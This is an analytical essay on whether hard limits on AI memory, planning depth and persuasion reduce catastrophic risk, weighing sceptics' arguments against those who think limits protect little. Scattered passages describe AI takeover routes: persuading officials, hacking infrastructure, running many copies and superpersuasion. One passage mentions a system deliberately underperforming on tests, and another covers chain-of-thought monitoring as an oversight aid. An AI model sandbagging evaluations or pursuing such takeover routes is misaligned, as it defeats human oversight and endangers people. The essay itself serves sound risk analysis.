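# Whether hard limits on memory, planning or manipulation constrain the risk from advanced AI

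## What a capability limit is and how it could reduce risk

A capability limit is a bound on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Some limits come from physics and logic, some from the world in which the system acts, and others from the system's design or its current skill. Limits matter to the debate about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the loss of human control over society, because many of the feared scenarios appear to require extraordinary abilities. To take over a country, for example, an AI would seem to need to make a long and intricate plan, predict how its opponents will respond, and persuade officials and engineers to help it. If AI systems cannot acquire those abilities, such scenarios become less likely, though researchers disagree about how much less likely.

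A system might reason about chemistry or computer code as well as a specialist does, yet forget every conversation when it ends, fail at plans longer than four or five steps, and be unable to persuade strangers to do much. On its own, it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, because it would lose track of any project longer than an afternoon. But an operator can save its notes in a file and give them back the next morning. Someone with their own plan may want the system only for the chemistry. And an intruder can get in through a software flaw without persuading anyone. Whether such a system could contribute to a catastrophe therefore depends less on how severe its limits are than on whether causing the harm requires the abilities they restrict.

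### Memory, planning and persuasion

Working memory is the information that a mind or system can hold and combine at once. People can hold only a small amount. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Kaj Sotala, 2017) cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that when people mentally simulate how a situation will unfold, the simulation tends to contain about three causal factors and six transitions. Klein suspected that limited working memory keeps the simulations this small.

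The nearest equivalent to working memory in a language model (a program that learns from text to predict what comes next) is its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Engineers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) assesses Google's Gemma 4 models at a length of 256,000 tokens, roughly two novels. A model's ability to take in that much text does not show that it has a large working memory, because working memory involves combining information as well as holding it. Sotala similarly argues that adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory, and that differences between people may reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. A system can also use external memory, meaning notes, files or databases that it writes and later reads back.

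A language model produces text one token at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network from the first layer to the last. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass allows only so many consecutive steps of computation. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, gets around this limit because each written token becomes input that the next pass can build on. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that in the Transformer, the standard design for language models, the chain of thought is the only channel from later layers back to earlier ones, so a sufficiently long calculation has to pass through it.

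Planning depth is the number of steps a system can work out ahead when each step depends on the result of the one before. Time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A system with a time horizon of two hours at 50 per cent finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. A system with little planning depth may still have a long time horizon, because it may be able to finish a long task by acting, checking what happened and correcting itself.

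Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or bypassing their judgement. A leaflet that accurately reports the results of a vaccine trial may persuade people without manipulating them, whereas forging a message from a relative in distress is manipulation. Because the difference is in the method rather than the size of the effect, a system that never deceives anyone might still persuade a great many people.

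### Four kinds of limit

The hardest limits are physical and logical. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a physical example: erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation. The logical examples come from complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions when chance affects their outcomes. If certain widely believed conjectures hold, no computation with only a few consecutive steps can solve this planning problem in general, even with a very large number of processors running in parallel.

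Training cannot change a theorem or a law of physics. But the theorem only rules out solving the general problem in a few consecutive steps, and a designer can build a system that takes more. It also doesn't establish how well a system limited to a few steps could do with an approximate plan, or on the particular cases it needs to solve. Similarly, the energy limit sets a minimum but doesn't establish how close to that minimum a dangerous system would have to operate.

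Environmental limits come from the world in which the system acts. One is chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties over time in some systems. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess from historical climate records. It argues that chaos would limit even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, because no instrument measures the starting conditions perfectly. Another limit is scarce data. Amodei observes that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose among them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same results.

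The need to protect people can also slow AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety concerns kept developers from scaling up trial and error on the road.

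Better tools loosen some environmental limits much more than others. A larger particle accelerator can produce missing data, while better weather instruments extend forecasts only slightly. Amodei expects many constraints that are hard in the short run to loosen as AI helps find ways around them. Human constraints such as laws and ethical scruples protect only against a system that respects them, and he acknowledges that an AI that doesn't is the case people worry about. Physical resistance by people, however, does not depend on the system's cooperation.

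Architectural limits, such as the context window and the fixed number of layers, come from the design of the system. More training on the same design does not remove them, but a new design can. Tools sometimes can too, since a model that keeps files has less need of a large window. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) examines how much consecutive computation models can do between one readable token and the next. It finds that in models with published weights this amount has grown slowly over recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's present frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in the depth of their computation. Because this record reflects what developers chose to build, it is weak evidence about what is possible. Designs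 that feed a network's internal states back into it without turning them into words could greatly increase the depth.

A limit is one of present skill when a system fails at something that its design, its surroundings and the laws of physics would all allow. This kind of limit is the easiest to shift. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), a report on how developers might justify the claim that a system is safe, lists several ways this can happen without a new model. A user can write a better prompt, or a developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. Engineers can also add scaffolding, the report's term for methods and software that get more out of a model, such as chain of thought. A system may even improve while in use. The report gives the hypothetical example of a system that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon until it has trained on hundreds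 of conversations with biology professors and inferred the steps it was missing.

Different kinds of limit can produce much the same failed test. If a model cannot complete a twelve-step plan, it may have too few layers or too little training, or the plan may depend on an event that nobody could have foreseen. These explanations support very different forecasts, because the next round of training might make up for too little practice, but the event will still be unforeseeable in twenty years. Anyone who relies on a limit therefore has to show both that it exists and what kind it is.

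### The argument in premises

The claim that limits keep people safe is set out below, where A is an ability such as planning or persuasion and X is some level of that ability.

1. Requirement: a catastrophe requires ability A at level X.
2. Ceiling: AI systems will stay below X.
3. No substitute: nothing else can do the work of A.
4. Conclusion: the limit protects us from the catastrophe.

The requirement premise already contains the no-substitute premise, since a catastrophe does not require an ability if something else would do. They are still worth separating because they call for different evidence. Someone can support the requirement premise by studying one route to disaster in detail, such as how conspirators have seized governments in the past. The no-substitute premise covers every other route, including those that nobody has thought of. The ceiling premise has to hold for every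 system that anyone runs during the period in question, together with its tools and human helpers, so a test of one model without them covers only a small part of it.

Suppose persuasion has a hard limit, so that no AI will ever be much more persuasive than a good salesman. That limit would reduce the risk of an AI talking a nation into surrender, but not the risk of one disabling a power grid through a flaw in the control software, because that attack does not require persuasion.

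The premise can also fail because someone has set X too high. Sotala retells Klein's example of a professor who used three variables (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and a few transitions to predict fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. Less sophisticated experts could name two of the variables but produced no simulation. One example proves little, but it suggests that a person with ordinary working memory can make useful predictions about a whole country. People with ordinary working memory have also planned many wars and coups, so a limit set at the human level does not rule out either ability.

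The ceiling premise can fail in two ways. Ability may rise past X, either through the same means that raise present skill or through a change of architecture. Or it may have been above X all along, and the testers missed it. The second is a failure of elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. *Safety Cases* warns that careful prompting sometimes produces much higher performance, and that more advanced systems might deliberately do badly. Its remedy is a safety margin, which is a large enough gap between what a system can do and what a given harm would require to allow for such surprises.

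Sotala borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between minds that outdo humans by thinking faster, by working together in great numbers, or by being qualitatively smarter. If a limit applied only to how smart a single system can be, speed and numbers could still substitute for intelligence. Amodei describes a future in which millions of copies of one model each work at ten to a hundred times human speed and cooperate when they need to. A system can also use a file in place of memory, and it may be able to pay a technician it cannot persuade.

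Substitution has limits, however, which gives the defender of the argument a good reply. When every step needs the result of the step before, a million copies finish no sooner than one. The complexity results that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use make this precise for certain problems. Amodei says something similar about laboratory science, where experiments often have to be done in sequence and cells take time to grow. Faster thinking would help with a long calculation but do little to speed up cell growth. Whether the no-substitute premise holds therefore varies between abilities, and even between tasks that use the same ability.

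The argument needs all three premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If someone gives each premise a probability of 90 per cent, the probability that all three are true is at least 70 per cent, or about 73 per cent if the premises are independent. A false premise would remove one reason for thinking a catastrophe impossible, but other obstacles might remain, so a 30 per cent chance that a premise is false is not a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe.

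A limit can also reduce risk without making anything impossible. It may slow an attack down, giving people time to notice and respond. It may also force a system to do its work where people can see it. A model that must write out its long calculations leaves a text that a monitor can read, and several researchers would like to preserve that weakness for this reason. These weaker claims are easier to defend than the full argument, but they offer less assurance of safety. A delay helps only if people use it to respond, and a written plan helps only if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and somebody reads it.

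There are three positions on this argument. The first is that limits will keep AI near human power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized", expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations. The second is that limits exist but protect little, because a limit need not be anywhere near the human level, a point Sotala makes about prediction. The third is that measured limits provide a safety margin for a time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that the first formal arguments for the safety of advanced systems will rest on what those systems cannot do, and that later systems will be too capable for such arguments to hold.

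## The case that limits keep advanced AI near human power

People who expect AI to stay near human power usually still expect it to keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery. These sceptics doubt that such gains would leave people helpless. An AI that tried to take control would face opponents with their own computers, institutions and AI systems, and the sceptics think its lead over them would be small in the abilities that matter most. Four arguments support this view, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

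### Universality

Some writers compare the gap between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and an ant. Defenders of universality reply that no such gap can exist, because human minds have already passed the only threshold that matters.

The argument comes from the theory of computation. A simple device can do only certain kinds of calculation, but once a machine can perform a small set of basic operations, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A newer computer is faster and holds more, but it can't do new kinds of calculation. The physicist David Deutsch applies a similar idea to people. He calls them universal explainers because he thinks they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. The novelist Greg Egan directly compares minds to computers. He suspects that other beings might think faster than humans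 or know more facts, but would reason with the same general-purpose tools.

The argument needs three premises. The first is that minds, like computers, have a threshold of generality beyond which there are no further kinds of understanding. The second is that humans have crossed it, as their languages and mathematics show. The third is that when an unaided person cannot grasp an idea, the only obstacle is limited working memory, which pen and paper or a laptop can overcome. If all three are true, a person could eventually understand anything an AI could. The AI would differ only in degree, perhaps by thinking faster, remembering more and working on many problems at once.

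One objection is that an ant's nervous system may also be a universal computer in the technical sense, yet ants don't do physics. Defenders answer that what matters is the ability to learn to follow an arbitrary procedure, not the hardware. People, unlike ants, have this ability, and people worked out the theory of universal computation.

Barak and Edelman offer a version that relies less on what one person can do. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each follow a simple rule, no single cell can do much, but enough of them together can simulate any machine. Language, the printing press and the internet have let people combine in a similar way. They argue that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck for human achievement since language developed. Newton got further than Archimedes because he had more work to build on, not because he was smarter. They also point out that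 undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover, with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. If an AI made a discovery of that size, people might be able to understand it even though they could not have made it themselves.

Universality alone would not keep an AI near human power, because a large enough speed advantage could still be decisive. The sceptic must also show that extra speed and memory bring diminishing returns. One reason to think they do is that the number of possible plans often grows exponentially with their length. If each step offers ten options, a planner that checks every sequence needs ten times as much computation for each added step, so a system a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time. But this is a worst case, since good chess programs and good human planners ignore most options.

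A harder objection to answer is that people may differ in what they can ever understand. Could a person with an IQ of 70 master quantum physics, given a laptop and unlimited time? If not, could a person with an IQ of 90? A defender who believes in a sharp threshold has to say where among humans it falls, and why being ten points below it makes some ideas impossible to learn when being ten points above it only speeds up learning. If the threshold is gradual, some mind might be able to understand more than the cleverest human can. The collective version avoids part of this problem, since it requires only that humanity contain enough people who can learn and explain. But universality then belongs to a civilisation working over centuries, which might not help people respond to an attack that lasts only days.

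The claim is also hard to test, because if some ideas were beyond every human mind, nobody could name one. Even if it is true, it only concerns what people can understand eventually. A medieval lord could have learned how gunpowder works, but that ability would not have helped him if someone used it against his walls before he had learned.

### Human ability already includes tools

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the property that matters is power, defined as the ability to modify one's environment, and that people have gained it mainly through knowledge and technology. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate, and in that sense they are superintelligent compared with their pre-technological ancestors, although the biological differences are small. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool of this kind. They therefore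 compare an AI with people who are using AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

They acknowledge that human thought is slow. In chess, a human partner can now do little better than defer to the machine. But they think few real tasks require long calculations at high speed or very fast reactions. When a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the whole system.

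Narayanan and Kapoor's other premise is that in many areas, including some that are prominent in fears about AI, human performance is already close to the limit set by "irreducible error". This is the part of a forecast's error that comes from randomness in the event itself. A better forecaster can reduce the error that comes from poor information or poor reasoning, but nobody can remove this part. A person guessing the toss of a fair coin will be right half the time, however intelligent they are.

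They therefore predict that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams of people with simple automated tools, at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The prediction about persuasion is much narrower because it specifies self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to report whether they believed a claim, while others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any pressure from a machine, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests show whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. They also admit that their predictions are not fully precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited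 patience when persuading someone or poor calibration (giving probabilities that do not match how often events occur).

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, objected to the forecasting prediction. He argued that humans did not evolve to get the best possible score in forecasting contests, and he saw no reason to think that evolution had stopped exactly at the ceiling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) repeat both of their predictions in the original words and reply that they never meant a biologically fixed ability. They add that irreducible error can change over time, since better polling improves forecasts and AI-assisted research on forecasting methods may do so too. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from enormous amounts of computation, so trained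 people with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data.

Letting humans use AI tools makes it more plausible that limits keep advanced AI near human power, but makes the claim harder to test. If the human team may use any AI it likes, no AI can beat it by much, because the team could copy the AI's answer. The prediction is informative only while the human team's tools remain simple.

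Critics disagree about whether the original essay's two predictions are holding up. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, says both are already false or soon will be. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, is more cautious. He judges the best human and AI forecasters too close to tell apart, and says that despite long thought he has found no decisive refutation of the forecasting prediction. He treats forecasting as a test case, because if AI levels off near the best humans there, it may do the same in persuasion and research. Daniel Reeves, in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, rejects that inference. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, but he thinks forecasting is unusual and that in most domains humans are far from the best possible performance. If he is right, a real limit on predicting elections would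 be little evidence of similar limits on hacking or weapons design.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that such ceilings protect people from every harm, and their essay leaves out military AI. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their account of slow adoption does not extend to misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The outcome of misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in its defences.

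In September 2026 Narayanan added that people would remain a bottleneck even if AI could do every task that anyone can specify, because work also includes essential steps between tasks that are hard to formalise. He made an exception for full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI systems build their own successors, because the balance of control between people and machines can break down there. The 2025 guide had already acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The protection therefore depends partly on developers keeping people in the process, which is a policy rather than a capability limit.

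### Why an advantage might shrink as plans lengthen

Barak and Edelman make this case about planning. They call a goal short-term if its product can be judged on its own merits, as a bridge design or a piece of software can. A long-term goal, such as maximising a country's wealth over the next generation or taking over the world, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

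They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But such an AI could take control only if a stronger hypothesis is also true, that in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Otherwise people could compete with it by using AIs with short-term goals. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm that consists entirely of AI. Since both have excellent engineering, the all-AI firm has a decisive advantage only if AI is also far better than people at strategy.

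They make six claims against the stronger hypothesis:

1. Skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the time horizon grows.
2. Engineers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from long-term systems.
3. Scaling laws may set how well a system can perform with a given amount of data and computation.
4. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon grows.
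5. Some powerful AI systems will therefore come from training on short-term objectives.
6. A long-term goal will reliably emerge from short-term training only if it is correlated with the training objective or causally related to it.

The argument depends mostly on claim 1. Barak and Edelman compare strategy with weather forecasting, where sophisticated models lose their lead over simple ones as the forecast extends further ahead. They expect the same pattern when planning for companies and countries, because so many unpredictable people interact in them. On their view, even a very able planner does no better beyond some horizon than someone using a rule of thumb.

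They also look for this pattern among human leaders. They reason that if long-range strategy depended on processing information well, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above the average. They test this with figures that Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
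|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The leaders score above average, but the doctors, economists and lawyers score higher and earn less. This fits Claim 1, but there are other possible explanations. Doctors and lawyers have to pass difficult exams to enter their professions, which partly explains their high scores. Voters and company boards may choose leaders for their confidence or connections, even if cleverer candidates would do better. Barak and Edelman find this implausible for companies, given how much firms pay their chief executives. Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, as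 one would expect if ability helped in running a more complex organisation. Everyone in the table falls within the human range, so the figures cannot show what a mind far outside that range would achieve.

For Claim 2, Barak and Edelman give the example of Stockfish, a chess program that borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and now beats programs that learned by reinforcement. They add that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. An AI adviser could therefore explain a proposal, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, in terms that people can evaluate. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy with no short justification, like a queen sacrifice that can be justified only by working through a vast number of possible continuations. The board would have to trust it blindly, which Barak and Edelman think a sensible board would not do. In Claim 3, they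 dispute the idea that an AI could improve itself without limit by rewriting its own code. If performance depends mainly on data and hardware, better code will bring diminishing returns.

Claim 4 rests on simple probability. Suppose a system receives a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of avoiding a dead end. If the steps are independent, the chance of reaching the reward is *p*^*H*. With *p* at 95 per cent, the system finishes a ten-step task about 60 per cent of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 0.6 per cent of the time. With so few rewards, it has almost nothing to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is rarely possible in the real world.

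Barak and Edelman expect training to fix most of an AI system's fundamental abilities, which is their answer to the objection that an AI could learn long-range strategy on the job. They note that a worker takes in roughly two million tokens a year, while an AI might train on a trillion, or 500,000 years' worth (they say five million, which appears to be a slip). They illustrate Claim 6 with GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict one token at a time. If its goal had been to maximize its total score over a long text, it could have written "blah" over and over, accepting a few bad predictions at first to make all the later ones easy. It did not, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

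Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Kapoor and Narayanan, with several co-authors, now see growing evidence that AI agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. This makes Claim 4 a weaker barrier in practice than it looked in 2022. It weakens Claim 1 less, because a long programming job whose result someone can check is still a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense.

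Barak and Edelman describe their claims as more likely true than false, but not proven. One reader commented under the essay that they have to show that no long-range strategy would give an AI a significant advantage, while the AI needs to find only one that does. Their argument also assumes that people will have short-term AI about as good as their opponent's, and that it will work for them reliably. Even if both assumptions hold, an AI no better at strategy than a human leader could do great harm. Barak and Edelman mention Stalin among those who have controlled nuclear weapons.

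### Doubts about superpersuasion

An AI without a body cannot load a lorry or connect a cable, so in many takeover scenarios it persuades people to act for it. Barak and Edelman also doubt that this would work. They observe that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little a large advantage in intelligence can help. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself.

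Caplan has chosen an extreme case. Persuasive power comes in degrees, which form a ladder of five levels:

1. Subhuman: the system is less persuasive than a friend or a good salesman, though it may explain a well-supported idea convincingly.
2. Ordinary human: it does about as well as someone close to the listener who really wants something.
3. Charismatic leader: it can give people new goals and lead some of them to devote their lives to a cause, as the most persuasive figures in history have done.
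4. Hypnotic: it has much stronger effects than any human, either by adapting a charismatic leader's appeal to each of a great many people (4a) or by methods that seem incomprehensible (4b).
5. Arbitrary control: it can make a person do anything their body is capable of.

Superpersuasion begins at level 4, and Caplan's ten words would require 4b or 5. At those levels, the sceptic mainly argues that intelligence cannot make up for a narrow channel. A chess program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces. Similarly, a system that can send a stranger only 500 words has few moves available, however well it chooses them. The system also receives little information. Two computers can show identical screens while running different operating systems, so an attack designed for one fails on the other. A conversation may reveal just as little about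 the other person's brain.

There is some evidence that precise outside control of a brain is possible. Researchers have used light to trigger and suppress seizures in rats, but they first had to insert proteins that made particular neurons sensitive to light, and they had to shine it directly on the exposed brain. Causing a seizure is also much cruder than making someone walk across a room and pick up a particular object. Hypnosis is closer to persuasion, but it seems to work only on willing and suggestible people, and the usual view is that it cannot make them harm themselves or others.

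For more ordinary kinds of persuasion, sceptics argue that much of what persuades people is really exchange. An employer offers money and status, and a friend offers company. Even a mediocre car salesman can offer a drive in a nice car. Intelligence alone gives an AI none of these things. People also know that they are dealing with a machine. They can close the laptop if it berates them, whereas a son who ignores his mother will have to face her the next time they meet.

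Famous persuaders may have succeeded more because of their circumstances than their skill. Rasputin gained his influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and people he had not won over eventually murdered him. Cults of personality have also needed posters and other ways of reaching the public. Copies of a charismatic leader would therefore not necessarily each start a movement.

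These doubts are strongest against levels 4b and 5. They do much less to rule out 4a, because a system that reached level 3 with individuals could speak to many people at once and adapt its approach to each. A sceptic can reply that advertisers and political campaigns already divide their audiences into groups, and that moving from a hundred groups to individuals may add little. Experiments on persuasion are relevant to that dispute, but the points about channels and exchange also depend on how people deploy the system, since an AI that talks to millions of people every day, controls money and helps to run their companies has a wide channel for influencing them and plenty to offer in exchange.

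## The case that limits exist but protect little

People who think that limits protect little agree with the sceptics that no mind, however intelligent, will forecast the weather for a particular day next year or talk every stranger into anything. But they think an AI could become far more powerful than people long before it reached such limits. They also think an AI with only human-level skill could be dangerous if there were enough copies of it, if training gave it the wrong goals, or if it won over the right people.

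### How far expertise could improve

Sotala defines intelligence as a kind of prediction. A mind is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from few observations, which actions will further its goals. AI research had no precise theory of how this ability develops, so he turned to psychologists' studies of human experts. On his reading, expertise consists of pattern recognition and mental simulation. Experts recognize what kind of situation they are in and what usually works in it. When a situation is unfamiliar, they try out actions in their imagination.

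One of Klein's cases shows how much pattern recognition can do alone. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire, with little effect. The room was oddly quiet, and hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they left. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed, and at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein's explanation is that the scene did not match what the lieutenant expected of a kitchen fire.

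Experts learn to recognize patterns only if they find out whether their judgments were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters get this feedback, and they perform well. Intelligence analysts often don't, and they are among the poor performers in a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Sotala cites. A field must also have what Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call validity, a stable link between what an expert can observe and what happens next. They think long-term political forecasting has almost none. War and poker are uncertain too, but in both a good move reliably improves the odds. This matters for the argument about limits because an AI in a conflict with people would not have to foresee the outcome if it kept making better moves than they did.

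Sotala then asks how far an AI could improve on each part of expertise. For simulation, his main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose best participants were called superforecasters. After the first year, the superforecasters had a Brier score (a measure of error on which 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5) of 0.25, against 0.37 for the other participants. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting, across many questions, so Sotala infers that they did not consider vastly more factors than the others. If so, looking three times as far ahead did not require an exponential increase in effort.

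The superforecaster Bill Flack was asked to predict whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains. He first checked whether traces could survive for years. He then listed the ways polonium could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian enemy, and contamination of the body after death to frame Israel, and researched what each would have required. A person has to research these possibilities one at a time while keeping the whole question in mind, but an AI could give each one to a separate process and have another combine the results.

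Pattern recognition might improve even more, because how predictable a field is depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of which signs to use. Sotala thinks individual human behaviour could become more predictable in the same way. By the time he wrote, programs could already use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could.

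None of this shows where improvement would stop, and Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns at some point. But the width of the birth canal, the energy a brain consumes and the speed of signals in neurons all limit human intelligence. These limits have nothing to do with the point at which more intelligence stops being useful, so it would be a coincidence if human intelligence had stopped there. Sotala also cites a long-running American study of exceptionally able young people. About 1 per cent of the general population earns a patent. In the study, the figure was 3.8 per cent for the lowest quarter of the top 1 per cent in ability, 7.5 per cent for the highest quarter, and 19 per cent for a group selected at the level of one in 10,000.

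Those figures suggest that greater ability keeps bringing more success in science and invention, at least within the human range. They do not show that it helps as much in politics or war, and the Swedish data on leaders that Barak and Edelman use give some reason to doubt that it does.

Sotala accepts that no AI could make a single plan for world conquest that covered every possibility. He expects its advantage to come from adapting faster than its opponents, much as a strong player can win a game without planning all of it at the first move. Superforecasters showed no ability to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they could answer questions about what would follow, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

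A sceptic can accept the point about coincidence and still question how large an AI's advantage would be, which Sotala calls unclear. A more intelligent mind would still get little feedback in fields that offer little, and the accuracy of even good political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Sotala's analysis also leaves out the other technology that would exist by then. People facing a general AI would probably have many specialised AI systems, and could use some of them to detect it and respond.

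### Past ceilings that turned out to be too low

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In it, Alexander objects that evolution had no reason to stop at the best possible forecasting score. The reply accepts that some error is irreducible, but its main complaint is that there is no single "human level" at which to put the limit. The best forecaster in a village of a hundred people will usually lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world.

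Methods also improve. The AI Futures Project imagines someone trying to name the upper limit of forecasting at different dates. They would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. Each time, they would have set the limit too low by basing it on the best performance anyone had seen. The group compares this to concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest human runs at that speed. It concedes, however, that forecasting was a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to choose, and that it may have less room for improvement than most fields.

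It gives a similar answer to their example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The delay therefore reflects how much data the software needed, and the group sees no reason why future systems should need more than people do. The comparison shows that the task itself didn't require twenty years, though it is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and other people move.

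*AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of protein structure prediction, the task of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. According to the post, human accuracy levelled off at about 40 per cent, but the program AlphaFold then reached about 90 per cent, so the plateau was not due to irreducible error. The post also gives the example of chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which a person and a computer played as a team, and in 2017 he was still arguing that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. According to the post, people stopped adding anything to these teams around 2013. If other fields follow chess, people will eventually add nothing there either, so the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, between an AI and people using AI, will be informative only for a time.

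These precedents differ from elections. A protein usually folds into much the same shape every time, so there was little randomness in the answer, and a chess program can play itself millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded the chess example. Broken records also don't show how far away a limit is, since records can keep falling by smaller and smaller amounts as they approach it. The precedents do establish that a plateau in human performance is poor evidence of a ceiling, so anyone who claims there is a ceiling has to explain what causes it.

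### Why hard problems do not stop a better planner

Some sceptics rely on computational complexity, which puts exact solutions to many large planning problems out of any computer's reach. The usual reply is that people face the same limits, and an AI can outperform them without exact solutions. Finding the best possible timetable for a large airline may be beyond any computer, but airlines only need a good one. Similarly, no chess program has worked out perfect play, but any good one will beat the world champion.

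Better judgement about which options to ignore can also matter more than raw speed. A planner that must check *b* options at each step, and has enough computation to check *C* sequences, can look ahead log *C* / log *b* steps. With ten options per step, a millionfold increase in computation lets it look six steps further ahead. If it learns to discard all but two of those options, the same increase adds almost twenty steps. Sotala makes a related argument from evolution, crediting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better organisation must account for much of the difference in ability, but the evolutionary record rules out the idea that every steady gain in intelligence needs an exponential increase in hardware.

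This reply is a strong answer to the claim that complexity keeps AI at the human level, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a modest advantage would be decisive. Chess players start with equal forces, but in a conflict with an AI, people would start with almost all the money, weapons and land. They would also have their own computers, which could use the same shortcuts.

### Many copies of an ordinary mind

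Even if no AI ever becomes more able than a good human professional, AI could gain an overwhelming advantage through numbers, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 processors and one copy needs ten of them to run, the developer can run 10,000 copies on the same machines the day training ends. Each copy can work 168 hours a week, while an employee works about 40. If each copy also works ten times as fast as a person, together they do the work of about 420,000 people.

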